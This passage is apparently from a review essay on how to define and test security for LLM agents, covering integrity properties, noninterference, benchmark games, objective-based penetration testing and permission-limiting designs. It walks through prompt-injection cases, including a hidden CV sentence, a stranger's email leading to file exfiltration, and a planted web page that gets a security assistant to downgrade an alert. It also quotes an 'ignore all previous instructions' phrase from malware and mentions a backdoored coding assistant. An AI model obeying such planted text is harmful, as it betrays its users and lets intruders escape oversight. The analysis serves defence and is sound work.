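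A lie about a degree is a harder case. Qu and colleagues call $\delta$ irrelevant if it leaves unchanged "the ground-truth answer that a correct reasoner would produce". If the ground truth is whether the candidate is qualified, the lie is irrelevant, and the agent would have to detect every false CV. If it is what a careful reader would conclude from the page, the lie is relevant and the property does not apply. Only the second reading is practical, and it also separates the hidden sentence from ordinary fraud, which was hard to do with the triad's definitions of integrity.

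The equation requires consistency but not good judgement, so an agent that gives every paper six out of ten satisfies it. A model whose answers vary from run to run can't satisfy it literally, so a usable version would have to compare probabilities.

*DIBench* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen. It uses a clean version of each task and a version with changes an app would normally allow, such as different titles or pictures. The agents sometimes finished a task with no visible fault but ended up with something other than the intended choice.

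*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) gives more reason to doubt the condition about irrelevant text. The researchers steered agents' decisions with a claim that was visible and true. Suppose a seller truthfully advertises recyclable packaging to a shopping agent. If a rival product is much better, a careful buyer would still choose the rival, and the property forbids the agent to switch to the advertised one. If the two products are almost equal, the packaging might be a good reason to switch, and there is no ground truth for how much it should count.

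### Whether the four are enough

Qu and colleagues argue that the properties are jointly sufficient by going through everything an agent can do in one step.

1. The agent can reason about what it has read. Untrusted data might distort the decision, but judgment integrity rules that out.
2. It can construct an action. It might choose a tool call the user never asked for, which instruction integrity rules out, or fill the call with data that should not be there, which data-flow integrity rules out.
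3. It can execute the action. The tool might do something undeclared, which tool integrity rules out.

Since every step is reasoning, constructing or executing, they conclude that no part of the process remains unprotected. Those three categories do seem to cover every step, but the list of ways to corrupt each one seems incomplete.

Banerjee and Aarne's backdoored coding assistant, which adds subtle flaws when it recognises American software, is one counterexample. The user's own code triggers the backdoor, so no untrusted data enters the context. The user asked for the code, and the tools that save it behave as declared. The flaws come from the model's weights, which are neither of the two sources. Qu and colleagues could treat the model as another component under tool integrity, but then someone would have to specify the model's behaviour in enough detail to check it.

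An attacker can also waste an agent's time. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lists endless planning, which exhausts the system's resources, among the threats to agents. A research agent might keep opening the links on a hostile site until its budget runs out. Each page could plausibly serve the user's request for thorough research, so it is hard to say which property the agent has violated. All four properties restrict what an agent does, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all, even though it does not reflect its user's intent.

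Sometimes the user is the attacker. When a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its instructions and approve a refund, the action traces back to an authenticated user, as instruction integrity requires. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the earlier work that Qu and colleagues set out to extend, handle this case better. Their four properties are:

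- **Task alignment.** The agent pursues only objectives that it has permission to pursue, including permission from the developer.
- **Action alignment.** Each action serves the current objective.
- **Source authorisation.** Commands come from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation.** Information stays within the permissions of the people it belongs to.

The refund violates task alignment. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) similarly writes constraints from the organisation, the agent's role and the developer into an explicit "Intent Profile". Both approaches suggest that "the user's intent" is too narrow a standard for any agent that, like Hardy's compiler, also works for somebody else.

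Action alignment also covers accidents. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, an agent that has to free up storage space deletes the production database. No attacker is involved and the agent is still trying to do the job its user gave it, so the four properties of Qu and colleagues do not cover the deletion. However, Qu and colleagues point out that the earlier framework assumes honest tools and does not address distorted reasoning.

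The earlier framework has a flaw of its own. Write $H$ for "the action serves the user's objective" and $S$ for "every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source". Siu and colleagues want to let an agent follow a recipe that its user has chosen, so their formula accepts an unauthenticated source if the action serves the objective. But the formula separately requires every action to serve the objective. Together the two conditions are

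$$H \wedge (S \vee H)$$

which is equivalent to $H$ alone, so the condition on sources never makes a difference. In their own example, a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when the recipe page tells it to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation, because a stranger chose the card, yet they also accept that the purchase serves the user's objective. The source condition in their formula is therefore satisfied.

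The delegation rule in Qu and colleagues' definition avoids this. A user who says "follow this recipe" has delegated the cooking but not the choice of card. The agent still has to work out how far the delegation goes, but at least the source of the instruction matters.

### How existing defences score

Qu and colleagues graded eleven defences against their properties. A defence is graded "full" if it provably enforces the property and "partial" if it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker might get round. The defences in the lower part of the table are for OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose users install skills written by strangers.

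| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield, DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed where a written policy applies | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
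| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

PromptArmor and PIA-Detection use language models to find and remove injected instructions. TaskShield and DRIFT compare tool calls with the user's task, and Progent enforces written rules about which calls an agent may make. CaMeL plans its tool calls from the user's request alone. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and networks.

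The general defences ignore tool integrity because their designers assumed that tools were trustworthy. A sandbox helps against malicious tools, but a malicious skill can still misuse whatever access the sandbox allows. Inspecting a skill's code before installation also helps, but the inspector can miss behaviour that the skill's author has disguised.

Judgment integrity is the larger gap. Six of the eleven defences do nothing for it, and the others help mainly when the distorting text looks like an injected instruction. Running CaMeL inside a good sandbox would cover the other three properties fairly well, but an agent that reviews papers would be as open to flattery as before. CaMeL protects the choice of tools by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but a reviewing agent has to read the untrusted paper in order to judge it.

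Qu and colleagues graded the systems by examining their designs, without attacking them. Their "full" grade for CaMeL's data flow looks generous. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL has no proof of soundness for the programs it generates, and they describe a leak. Suppose a program handles a customer's bank balance, which CaMeL labels as secret. CaMeL will block an email if the decision to send it depends directly on the balance. But the program can begin by marking the customer as rich, and clear the mark only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the step that clears the mark never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. The program can then send an email if the mark is still there, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. An attacker would first have to get such a program written, which CaMeL's design makes difficult,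 but a soundness proof would still have to rule the leak out.

### Noninterference

Garby and colleagues' standard of proof is a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982 for computers shared by people with different security clearances. SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, explains it in terms of two security domains. One domain is *noninterfering* with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. If $\ell$ stands for the inputs of uncleared users and $h$ for the inputs of cleared ones, then what the uncleared users see has to satisfy

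$$\text{out}(\ell, h) = \text{out}(\ell, h')$$

for every possible $h$ and $h'$. Suppose an uncleared clerk can check how much disk space is free, and the number falls whenever a cleared officer saves a file. The clerk has not opened anything secret, and every access check has worked, but the officer's activity has reached the clerk's screen. That violates noninterference.

Noninterference concerns what would have happened with different inputs, so a tester has to compare at least two runs to check it. The same definition can protect integrity if untrusted inputs replace secret ones and trusted outputs replace public ones. For the email assistant, a tester could rewrite the stranger's message and see whether the assistant sends different emails. The equation for judgment integrity has the same form, with a decision as the protected output.

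Strict noninterference would rule out most useful agents. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. Anyone can send a request, so a stranger's email causes the assistant to reveal private data, as the user intended. The usual remedy is *declassification*, a written policy that lists the permitted exceptions. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* uses very narrow exceptions. A coding agent may learn which file failed from a build log that anyone might have written to, but the log's contents may not determine which tool the agent uses or whether a change is marked as approved. In 400 test episodes, no unauthorised effect got past the checks, and the agent completed 231 of the tasks safely.

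Someone has to write such a policy for every task. Dongol tries to avoid this by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same controls but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn from it only what some input would also reveal through the reference agent. If a stranger's email tells the calendar assistant to send the calendar, the assistant may obey and still be relatively secure, because the stranger could have learned the same thing by requesting a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password-reset code, it is not relatively secure, because no meeting request would make the reference agent reveal one.

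This makes the task itself the policy, which is an elegant solution for leaks, but it does not cover an injection that makes an agent do damage without revealing anything. It also requires a complete plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, so it does not apply to an email assistant whose model chooses each tool call as it goes. A control that blocks every action also counts as secure, as it does under intent-to-execution integrity.

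Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes at runtime. A computer checked the proofs. Every value carries a label, and a program that relaxes the rules has to declare the exception. In tests of an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with CaMeL's policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

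### Permitted leakage and three games

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, turn noninterference into something a tester can estimate for an ordinary agent. They put the developer's instructions and the user's request in a trusted channel, and retrieved documents and tool results in an untrusted one. The tester then names a bad event, such as sending files to a stranger. A leakage function $L$ specifies what the agent may properly take from the untrusted text. Let $o$ be text that an attacker wrote, and $o_0$ a harmless text with the same permitted content. The agent meets the definition if, for every practical attacker,

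$$\big|\Pr[\text{bad} \mid o] - \Pr[\text{bad} \mid o_0]\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever} \quad L(o) = L(o_0)$$

In the inbox attack, $o$ is the stranger's email and $o_0$ is the same email without the hidden instruction. Suppose the assistant tries to send files to a stranger in 0.1% of runs with the harmless version and 3% with the hostile one. The difference is 2.9 percentage points, so the assistant meets the definition only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.029. The bad event can be the tool call itself, so an attempt counts even if no file is sent.

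Alpay and Alpay test the definition with three games. In each, the attacker wins if the model's output contains an exact code word or the name of a forbidden action.

- **Instruction integrity.** The user asks for a one-sentence summary of a document, such as a note about a failed login. A footer tells the model to ignore its instructions and print the code word.
- **Retrieval confidentiality.** The user asks about one customer's records. The context also contains another customer's passphrase and a comment telling the model to reveal it.
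- **Capability integrity.** The user permits a single tool, which creates support tickets. A tool result says that the next step is to send an external email.

Every hostile text has a harmless twin, so a tester can subtract any bad events that would have happened anyway.

### Labelling text and removing it

A developer can surround untrusted text with markers and tell the model that everything between them is data. Alpay and Alpay call this *annotation*. The passphrase is still in the context, so the outcome depends on how the model responds to the label. If the developer instead removes the other customer's record before the model runs, Alpay and Alpay call the channel *closed*. An engineer can confirm that it is closed by searching the text for the passphrase, without knowing anything about the model.

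They combine removal with a second check, a validator that inspects each proposed action before it takes effect. Let $q$ be the probability that the defence leaves the channel open, $\delta$ the probability that the model produces the forbidden output even though the channel is closed, and $r$ the probability that the validator misses a bad proposal. In the worst case, every open channel leads to a bad proposal. The probability of a bad proposal is then at most $q + (1 - q)\delta$, and the probability that one takes effect is at most

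$$r\big(q + (1 - q)\delta\big)$$

Suppose the defence misses one hostile text in five, so $q = 0.2$, and $\delta = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$. Then

$$0.05 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01) = 0.05 \times 0.208 = 0.0104$$

or about 1%. Almost all of this comes from the open channels. Reducing $\delta$ to zero would lower the bound only to 1%, while halving $q$ would lower it to about 0.55%.

The bound is valid, but its inputs are easy to underestimate. An attacker who finds a wording that the defence always misses raises $q$ to 1, and the bound rises to 5%. If the same wording also gets past the validator half the time, which could well happen if both checks use similar language models, the bound rises to 50%. Even if the true probability is 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 65%.

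Removal also requires knowing which text to remove. That is easy when a database labels each record with a customer's name. Nothing in the stranger's email marks the hostile sentence, though, and the user has asked for a summary of the whole message.

### Results on two small models

Alpay and Alpay tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B with no defence and with each of five defences. They ran both models under all six conditions on eight hostile texts per game and a harmless version of each, for a total of 576 runs. The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of 16 in each game, converted from the rates they report.

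| Defence | Treatment of untrusted text | Instruction | Confidentiality | Capability | Channels closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0% |
| Delimiters | Markers label it as data | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0% |
| Filter | Replaces suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 54% |
| Provenance gate | Removes other customers' secrets | 0 | 0 | 16 | 33% |
| Tool gate | Removes names of forbidden tools | 0 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
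| Combined | Filters, removes and labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

No attack succeeded in any run where the defence had closed the channel. The provenance gate stopped every leak but had no effect on forbidden actions, and the tool gate did the reverse, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

In total, 21 attacks succeeded with the delimiters and 18 with no defence. The delimiters reduced forbidden actions but tripled the leaks. Sixteen runs built from near-identical templates are too few to show whether telling a model which text is untrusted draws its attention to the secret.

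The instruction game cannot show which defences work, because none of its attacks succeeded against an undefended model. The combined defence's perfect score is unsurprising, since it deletes strings that look like code words and the attacker wins only by getting a code word printed. That result may not carry over to a company's real secrets, which do not come in a standard format, or to attackers who adapt their wording to the filter, which the attackers in this test did not do.

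Exact code words have the advantage that no second model has to judge the output. Finding the passphrase in the output proves a leak, but the test can miss leaks in which the model translates the passphrase, spells it backwards or describes it. It can also miss harmful actions that the tester never thought to name. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge these limits.

They also acknowledge that a larger model might behave differently. It might be better at ignoring a planted order or at understanding one that an attacker has phrased indirectly, and these runs can't show which effect would be stronger. They did not run the validator, so $r$ remains an assumption. They measured usefulness by looking for expected words in the replies to harmless texts. The undefended models scored only 0.36 out of 1 and the combined defence 0.34, so these scores are weak evidence of how much the defences would reduce usefulness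 on a real task.

### What was already in the triad

Data-flow integrity is mostly the same as confidentiality, because most violations of it are leaks. Qu and colleagues add a way to find the step at which a leak happens, by following marked data from one tool call to the next. One of their examples does concern integrity, though. An agent writes to the path of a file it was supposed to read, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

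Tool integrity is close to Pozzo and Crocker's rule that a text editor may change only the file its user has opened, and it would also have stopped Anderson's Trojan horse. But it covers slightly more than the triad. A skill that secretly uses a few per cent of a computer's processing power to mine cryptocurrency violates tool integrity because its behaviour is undeclared, even though it leaks no data, corrupts nothing and barely slows the machine.

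Instruction integrity adds more, at least to the official definitions. The inbox attack violates it as soon as the assistant acts on the stranger's order, even though the assistant has permission to send mail. Instruction integrity also relaxes Biba's rule in the way an email assistant needs. The agent may read and use untrusted text, provided that the authority for each action comes from somewhere else. Noninterference with permitted leakage is a mathematical form of the same compromise.

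Judgment integrity is the most distinctive of the four properties. When a system scores CVs, most official definitions of integrity cover either every wrong score or none, whereas judgment integrity covers only the scores that are wrong because of text that should not have affected them. Existing defences also do the least to protect this property.

The properties that Qu and colleagues define do not cover availability. An assistant that refuses to summarise any inbox containing a suspicious email would satisfy all of them, yet a stranger could disable it with one message. Anyone who replaced the triad with intent-to-execution integrity would have to add availability.

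## The case for judging security by the system's purpose

An email assistant that a stranger can disable with one message has failed at its job, even if it never acts against its user's intent. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed judging security by a system's purpose. They count an AI system as penetrated when an attacker causes AI-governed behaviour that defeats at least one operational objective, provided the attack is feasible under a stated threat model.

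An *operational objective* is an outcome the system exists to preserve, such as admitting only authorised people to a building. AI-governed behaviour is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, including its summaries, rankings and tool calls. The threat model defines who the attacker is and what they can reach, and an attack is feasible only if it stays within those limits. For example, altering a model's weights is feasible only if the threat model includes access to them.

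The definition does not mention the user's intent, so it can cover cases where the user is the attacker. If a shop's objective is to pay only valid refunds, a customer who talks its chatbot into paying an invalid one has penetrated the system.

### Resources, behaviour and objectives

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a system in three layers. The bottom layer is its resources: servers, code, credentials, databases, prompts and model weights. These produce its behaviour, which determines whether the system meets its objectives.

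In a conventional program, explicit code fixes most of the behaviour, so a tester can usually work out what harm an attacker could do from which resources the attacker controls. A model's behaviour also depends on what it reads or observes, so an attacker can change that behaviour and defeat the system's purpose without taking control of any resource. For example, someone might get into a building by holding a specially made image up to a face-recognition camera, without touching the authentication server.

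Bad behaviour doesn't always defeat the objective, however. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and used language models to decide which security alerts its analysts should see. In one set of three simulations, Google's Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of real attacks. Each of those attacks had also set off another alert that stayed open, so the analysts lost none of them. In three further simulations, they lost four attacks. Counting only the model's wrong verdicts would have greatly overstated the damage.

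### The downgraded alert

Allahbakhsh and colleagues' main example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. The assistant summarises alerts and logs, looks up outside reports, recommends a severity rating for each incident and can update the incident's ticket. A person must approve any destructive action. The objective is that nobody downgrades, closes or fails to escalate a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

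The attacker is an outsider with no login, no view of the system prompt and no access to the weights. But intruders write much of what a security team reads, because logs record the filenames, web addresses and commands that they chose. The attack could go like this:

1. The attacker sets up a web page that looks like a notice about a software update. It includes text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives.
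2. The attacker's activity elsewhere on the network sets off a serious alert that mentions the page's address.
3. The assistant retrieves the page to investigate, and its text enters the context.
4. The model treats that text as an instruction. It rates the incident as benign and leaves the suspicious address out of its summary.
5. The incident falls below the threshold for escalation, and the intruder gains time.

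The assistant itself changed the severity rating, using permission it was supposed to have. The attacker did not steal a credential from the security centre, break into its servers or tamper with its database.

Some companies already use models for this work. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees, interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), had deployed one to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places implausibly close together in time. Attackers have begun planting text meant to manipulate such tools. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware containing an order to ignore all previous instructions. The order failed against some of the models the researchers tried. The security company ESET found a subtler attempt in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the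 script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI code scanner refuse to read further.

A conventional test and an objective-based test of the assistant might produce these reports:

| | Conventional report | Objective-based report |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examined | Servers, accounts, databases and permissions | The route from an outside web page to the severity rating |
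| Evidence | No login bypassed, no privilege gained, no data stolen | The assistant escalates the alert normally but repeatedly downgrades it after reading the page |
| Finding | No compromise, with perhaps a note that the model made an error | An outsider can keep a serious incident from reaching an analyst |
| Remedy | None, or a request to improve the model | Separate retrieved text from instructions, require an analyst to confirm downgrades, check summaries against the original alert |

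The table is a little unfair to conventional testers. A good tester already considers disruption to the business, and might well call the false rating an improper change to a record. But the tester has to know how the assistant should have rated the alert to recognise that the rating is false, and a list of servers and permissions doesn't include that.

### Running the test

Allahbakhsh and colleagues set out six steps, which start from the objective and work back to the attack:

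1. **Define the objectives.** "The assistant should be reliable" is too vague to test. The rule about high-severity incidents is specific enough.
2. **Map the behaviour that affects them.** For this assistant, that includes its choice of evidence, its summaries, its severity ratings and its changes to tickets.
3. **Find the routes of influence.** The tester lists everything through which the attacker in the threat model could affect that behaviour, from web pages and log entries to stolen accounts.
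4. **Define failure in advance.** Here the assistant fails if, for instance, it recommends closing an incident despite evidence of compromise.
5. **Run the scenarios.** The tester processes a known alert without the planted text, then processes the same alert with it, and repeats the test because the model's behaviour may vary.
6. **Report the evidence.** The report connects what the attacker did to the objective that failed, and recommends a remedy.

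How testers define failure can completely change the result. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic security logs and had GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, analyse them. One attack used a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of "benign". When the model was asked for a summary and had no defence, none of its summaries explicitly labelled the malicious activity benign, but 96% left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A tester who counted only explicit "benign" labels would have reported that the attack never worked.

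### Telling an attack from a mistake

Models also misjudge alerts when nobody is attacking them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as penetration only if an attacker with the stated powers caused it and it violated a defined objective. A clumsy sentence in a summary does not qualify, nor does a severity rating that an analyst merely disagrees with. They distinguish five outcomes:

- **Confirmed penetration:** the attacker can induce the behaviour, and it violates an objective.
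- **Conditional penetration:** this happens only under particular settings or permissions.
- **Behavioural susceptibility:** the attacker can change the behaviour, but the tester has not shown that any objective fails.
- **Non-security model failure:** the system goes wrong, but the tester finds no feasible route by which an attacker caused it.
- **No observed penetration:** the attacks in the test did not work, though others might.

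Canale's simulations include a good example of susceptibility. An attacker twice persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each time another alert about the same attack remained open.

Testers need a comparison without the planted text to tell attacks from mistakes. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call for "a baseline run", but one run is not enough. Canale tested two Gemini models as simple filters. Without any planted text, one model erased every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, and the other did so for 17. Canale then planted crude instructions in every field that the attacker could write to. The weaker model closed one case because of the text, but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. About 10% of verdicts flipped between paired runs anyway, so a tester who saw a single alert disappear could easily have blamed the planted text for an ordinary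 mistake.

Canale also tried an attacker that rewrote its text after seeing each verdict. Among the attacks that the weaker model had not already missed, this attacker got the model to close 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that share. The texts that worked were cover stories rather than orders, such as one that described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent repair.

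An intruder's cover story is more like the job candidate's lie about a degree than the hidden sentence in the CV. It gives the model false evidence but no instruction, so it does not clearly violate instruction integrity. Under the objective-based definition, it counts as penetration if it leads the assistant to downgrade a serious incident. This seems right for a security team, because the intruder escapes notice either way. But the definition then also covers deceptions that might have fooled a human analyst, and these need a different remedy. Separating instructions from data would not expose a false claim of authorisation, but checking the claim against the company's records might.

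### Reporting a rate

The same attack may work on one run and fail on the next, so a report on an attack has to give its success rate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want the report to record the model version, prompts, sampling settings, retrieved documents, memory and tool permissions. It should also cover the threat model, the objective, the attacker's route and actions, the behaviour they induced, why that behaviour violated the objective, its impact and the remedy.

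Take an invented result in which the assistant downgrades a serious alert in 14 of 50 runs with the planted page. The observed rate is 28%, but another 50 runs would probably give a different figure. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate lies, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

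For 14 successes in 50 runs, the interval is about 17% to 42%. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, uses the same interval and reports technical failures separately. If the attack had never worked in 50 runs, the interval would still have reached about 7%, so "no observed penetration" can be weak reassurance.

Suppose the assistant also downgrades the alert in 4 of 50 runs *without* the planted page. The page then adds about 20 percentage points to the downgrade rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 35. The attack very probably works, but the test gives only a rough estimate of its effect.

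The report also has to define what counts as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for an attack with 392 chances to succeed on each request, and 31% for an attack with one chance. In its *Technical Blog*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes trying to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate across five tasks rose from 57% to 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times.

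*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, includes a measure of reliability over repeated trials. Applied to the invented result, in which the assistant resisted 36 of 50 attacks, it estimates the chance of resisting five in a row as

$$\binom{36}{5} \bigg/ \binom{50}{5} \approx 0.18$$

An attacker who could make five independent attempts would therefore succeed at least once about 82% of the time.

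Each of these figures applies only to the attack and system tested. Fifty runs with one web page show little about a page with different wording. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the model they were testing, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. Results can differ just as much between models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and measured how often eight models carried them out exactly. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's rate fell to 30% when its prompt told it not to execute fixes.

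Mistakes in grading can distort the rate too. Someone, or another model, has to decide whether each summary hides the attack. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises and $f$ the share of failures that the grader wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose the attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the grader correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The measured success rate will be about $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 14\%$, nearly three times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the grader separately for each system and type of attack, because its errors may differ between them.

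An average over several objectives can also hide the result that matters most. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that a rare failure may be intolerable if the system has enough authority, but leave scoring severity to future research.

### How broad the objective should be

Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer a framework and a worked illustration, but they did not build or attack the assistant. The trials by Canale and by Pandey and Bhujang show that planted text can mislead a model that triages alerts or reads logs, but neither compares objective-based testing with conventional testing. It is therefore unknown how many more serious problems objective-based testing would find.

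The proposal also depends heavily on how the organisation words its objectives. If the objective is "accurate triage", an intruder who works quietly enough to set off only a minor alert has arguably caused a violation. Security teams already call that evasion, and no detection system prevents all of it. If the objective is as broad as "the assistant should serve the company well", almost any error that an attacker contributed to would be a security failure. The same problem arises when integrity means correctness, although requiring an attacker still excludes pure accidents.

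A narrow objective misses some failures. An assistant that escalated every alert would never violate the rule about high-severity incidents, but it would overwhelm the analysts with false alarms. One that triaged perfectly but sent the company's logs to a stranger would also satisfy the rule. The organisation would need more objectives to cover false alarms and secrecy, and would probably end up adding confidentiality and availability back to the list. Someone also has to choose these objectives and state them before the test.

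The new definition also does not fully cover the old one, although Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe conventional penetration as a special case of theirs. A thief who copies the log database with a stolen password can violate confidentiality without inducing any AI-governed behaviour, so a tester would still need the conventional test to count the theft.

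## The case for limiting what an exposed model can do

The assistant in the security centre could downgrade an alert because it had permission to change tickets while it was reading an intruder's web page. A developer could have removed that permission without first deciding which property the attack violates or which objective it defeats. Some practitioners think security for language models should start with limiting permissions. They assume attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what it can do once it has read something an attacker could have written.

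### Privileges that drop

David C suggests measuring the risk by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. In the case of the email assistant, a stranger could search the user's files and send mail from the user's account. If that is unacceptable, the developer should add *deterministic* safeguards, which are ordinary code that applies a fixed rule without using a model. For example, a mail server could refuse to send this program's messages outside the company. A second model that judges whether an email looks suspicious does not qualify, because an attacker may fool that model too.

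Refused actions can also help organisations detect an attack. Attackers usually have to refine an injection over several attempts, so David C advises logging and investigating failed tool calls.

The NCSC post also cites a rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. While a stranger's email is in an assistant's context, the assistant may not search the user's files, because the stranger may not. It can still show the user a summary, since the stranger could already message the user.

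The rule is stricter than it sounds. If the context holds emails from $n$ senders, the assistant should keep only the privileges that the user and every sender share:

$$P = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

The assistant loses access to the sales folder if its context includes text from even one stranger among twenty colleagues. It regains its privileges only when the application starts a new context without that text.

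The rule also means that a model that has read a candidate's CV should not be able to approve the application, because candidates have no right to approve their own. The model could list the candidate's qualifications for the recruiter to judge, but the recruiter probably bought the system to avoid judging them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simpler test. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, because even if a filter catches 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

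The last capability is usually the easiest to remove. If the developer removes the assistant's mail-sending tool, the stranger has no obvious way to get the files out. But the developer also has to close the picture route that Rehberger found in eleven products, and stop the application from offering links whose addresses the model wrote.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

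- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant much like this one. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), deny it access to private data (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft (restricting C).

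Withdrawing the mail-sending tool therefore satisfies both rules, but they disagree about other versions of the assistant:

| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, searches files, sends to anyone | Present | Broken |
| Same, but has no way to send anything out | Absent | Satisfied |
| Same, but reads mail only from trusted senders | Absent | Satisfied |
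| Cannot send anything out, but can delete mail and files | Absent | Broken unless someone supervises |

The difference in the last row is easy to describe with the triad. Willison's rule concerns theft, so it protects confidentiality. Meta's rule also covers changes of state, so it protects integrity too, as well as availability if the stranger's email tells the assistant to delete everything. Meta names three outcomes it wants to prevent, which closely match the triad: stolen data, actions forced on the user's behalf and disrupted systems. Developers can apply either rule without classifying an attack, but they still have to decide which data is private and which systems are sensitive, and the triad is a reasonable guide to that.

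Neither rule covers the CV attack. A sentence hidden in a CV can raise its score even if the model only reads CVs and reports scores to the recruiter, without communicating with anyone else or changing any records. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

Letting an agent send messages to trusted recipients can also be unsafe. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which allowed agents to email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load images from an outside server, and the image requests could carry links that let an attacker download the user's files.

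### Six ways to build the limits in

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed menu and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to their last order.
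- **Plan, then execute.** The model chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, a hostile calendar entry can change the body of the email but not the recipient.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something tightly limited, such as yes or no. A hostile file can get itself counted as an invoice but can't affect how the system treats other files.
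- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and uses tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model handles the results by name, without seeing them.
- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a whole program in advance, and the program can call tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation.** The application deletes the user's own words before the model writes its reply, so a customer can't talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount.

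For screening CVs, they suggest map-reduce or the dual LLM. Under map-reduce, a sentence hidden in a CV might still raise that candidate's score but could not lower anyone else's.

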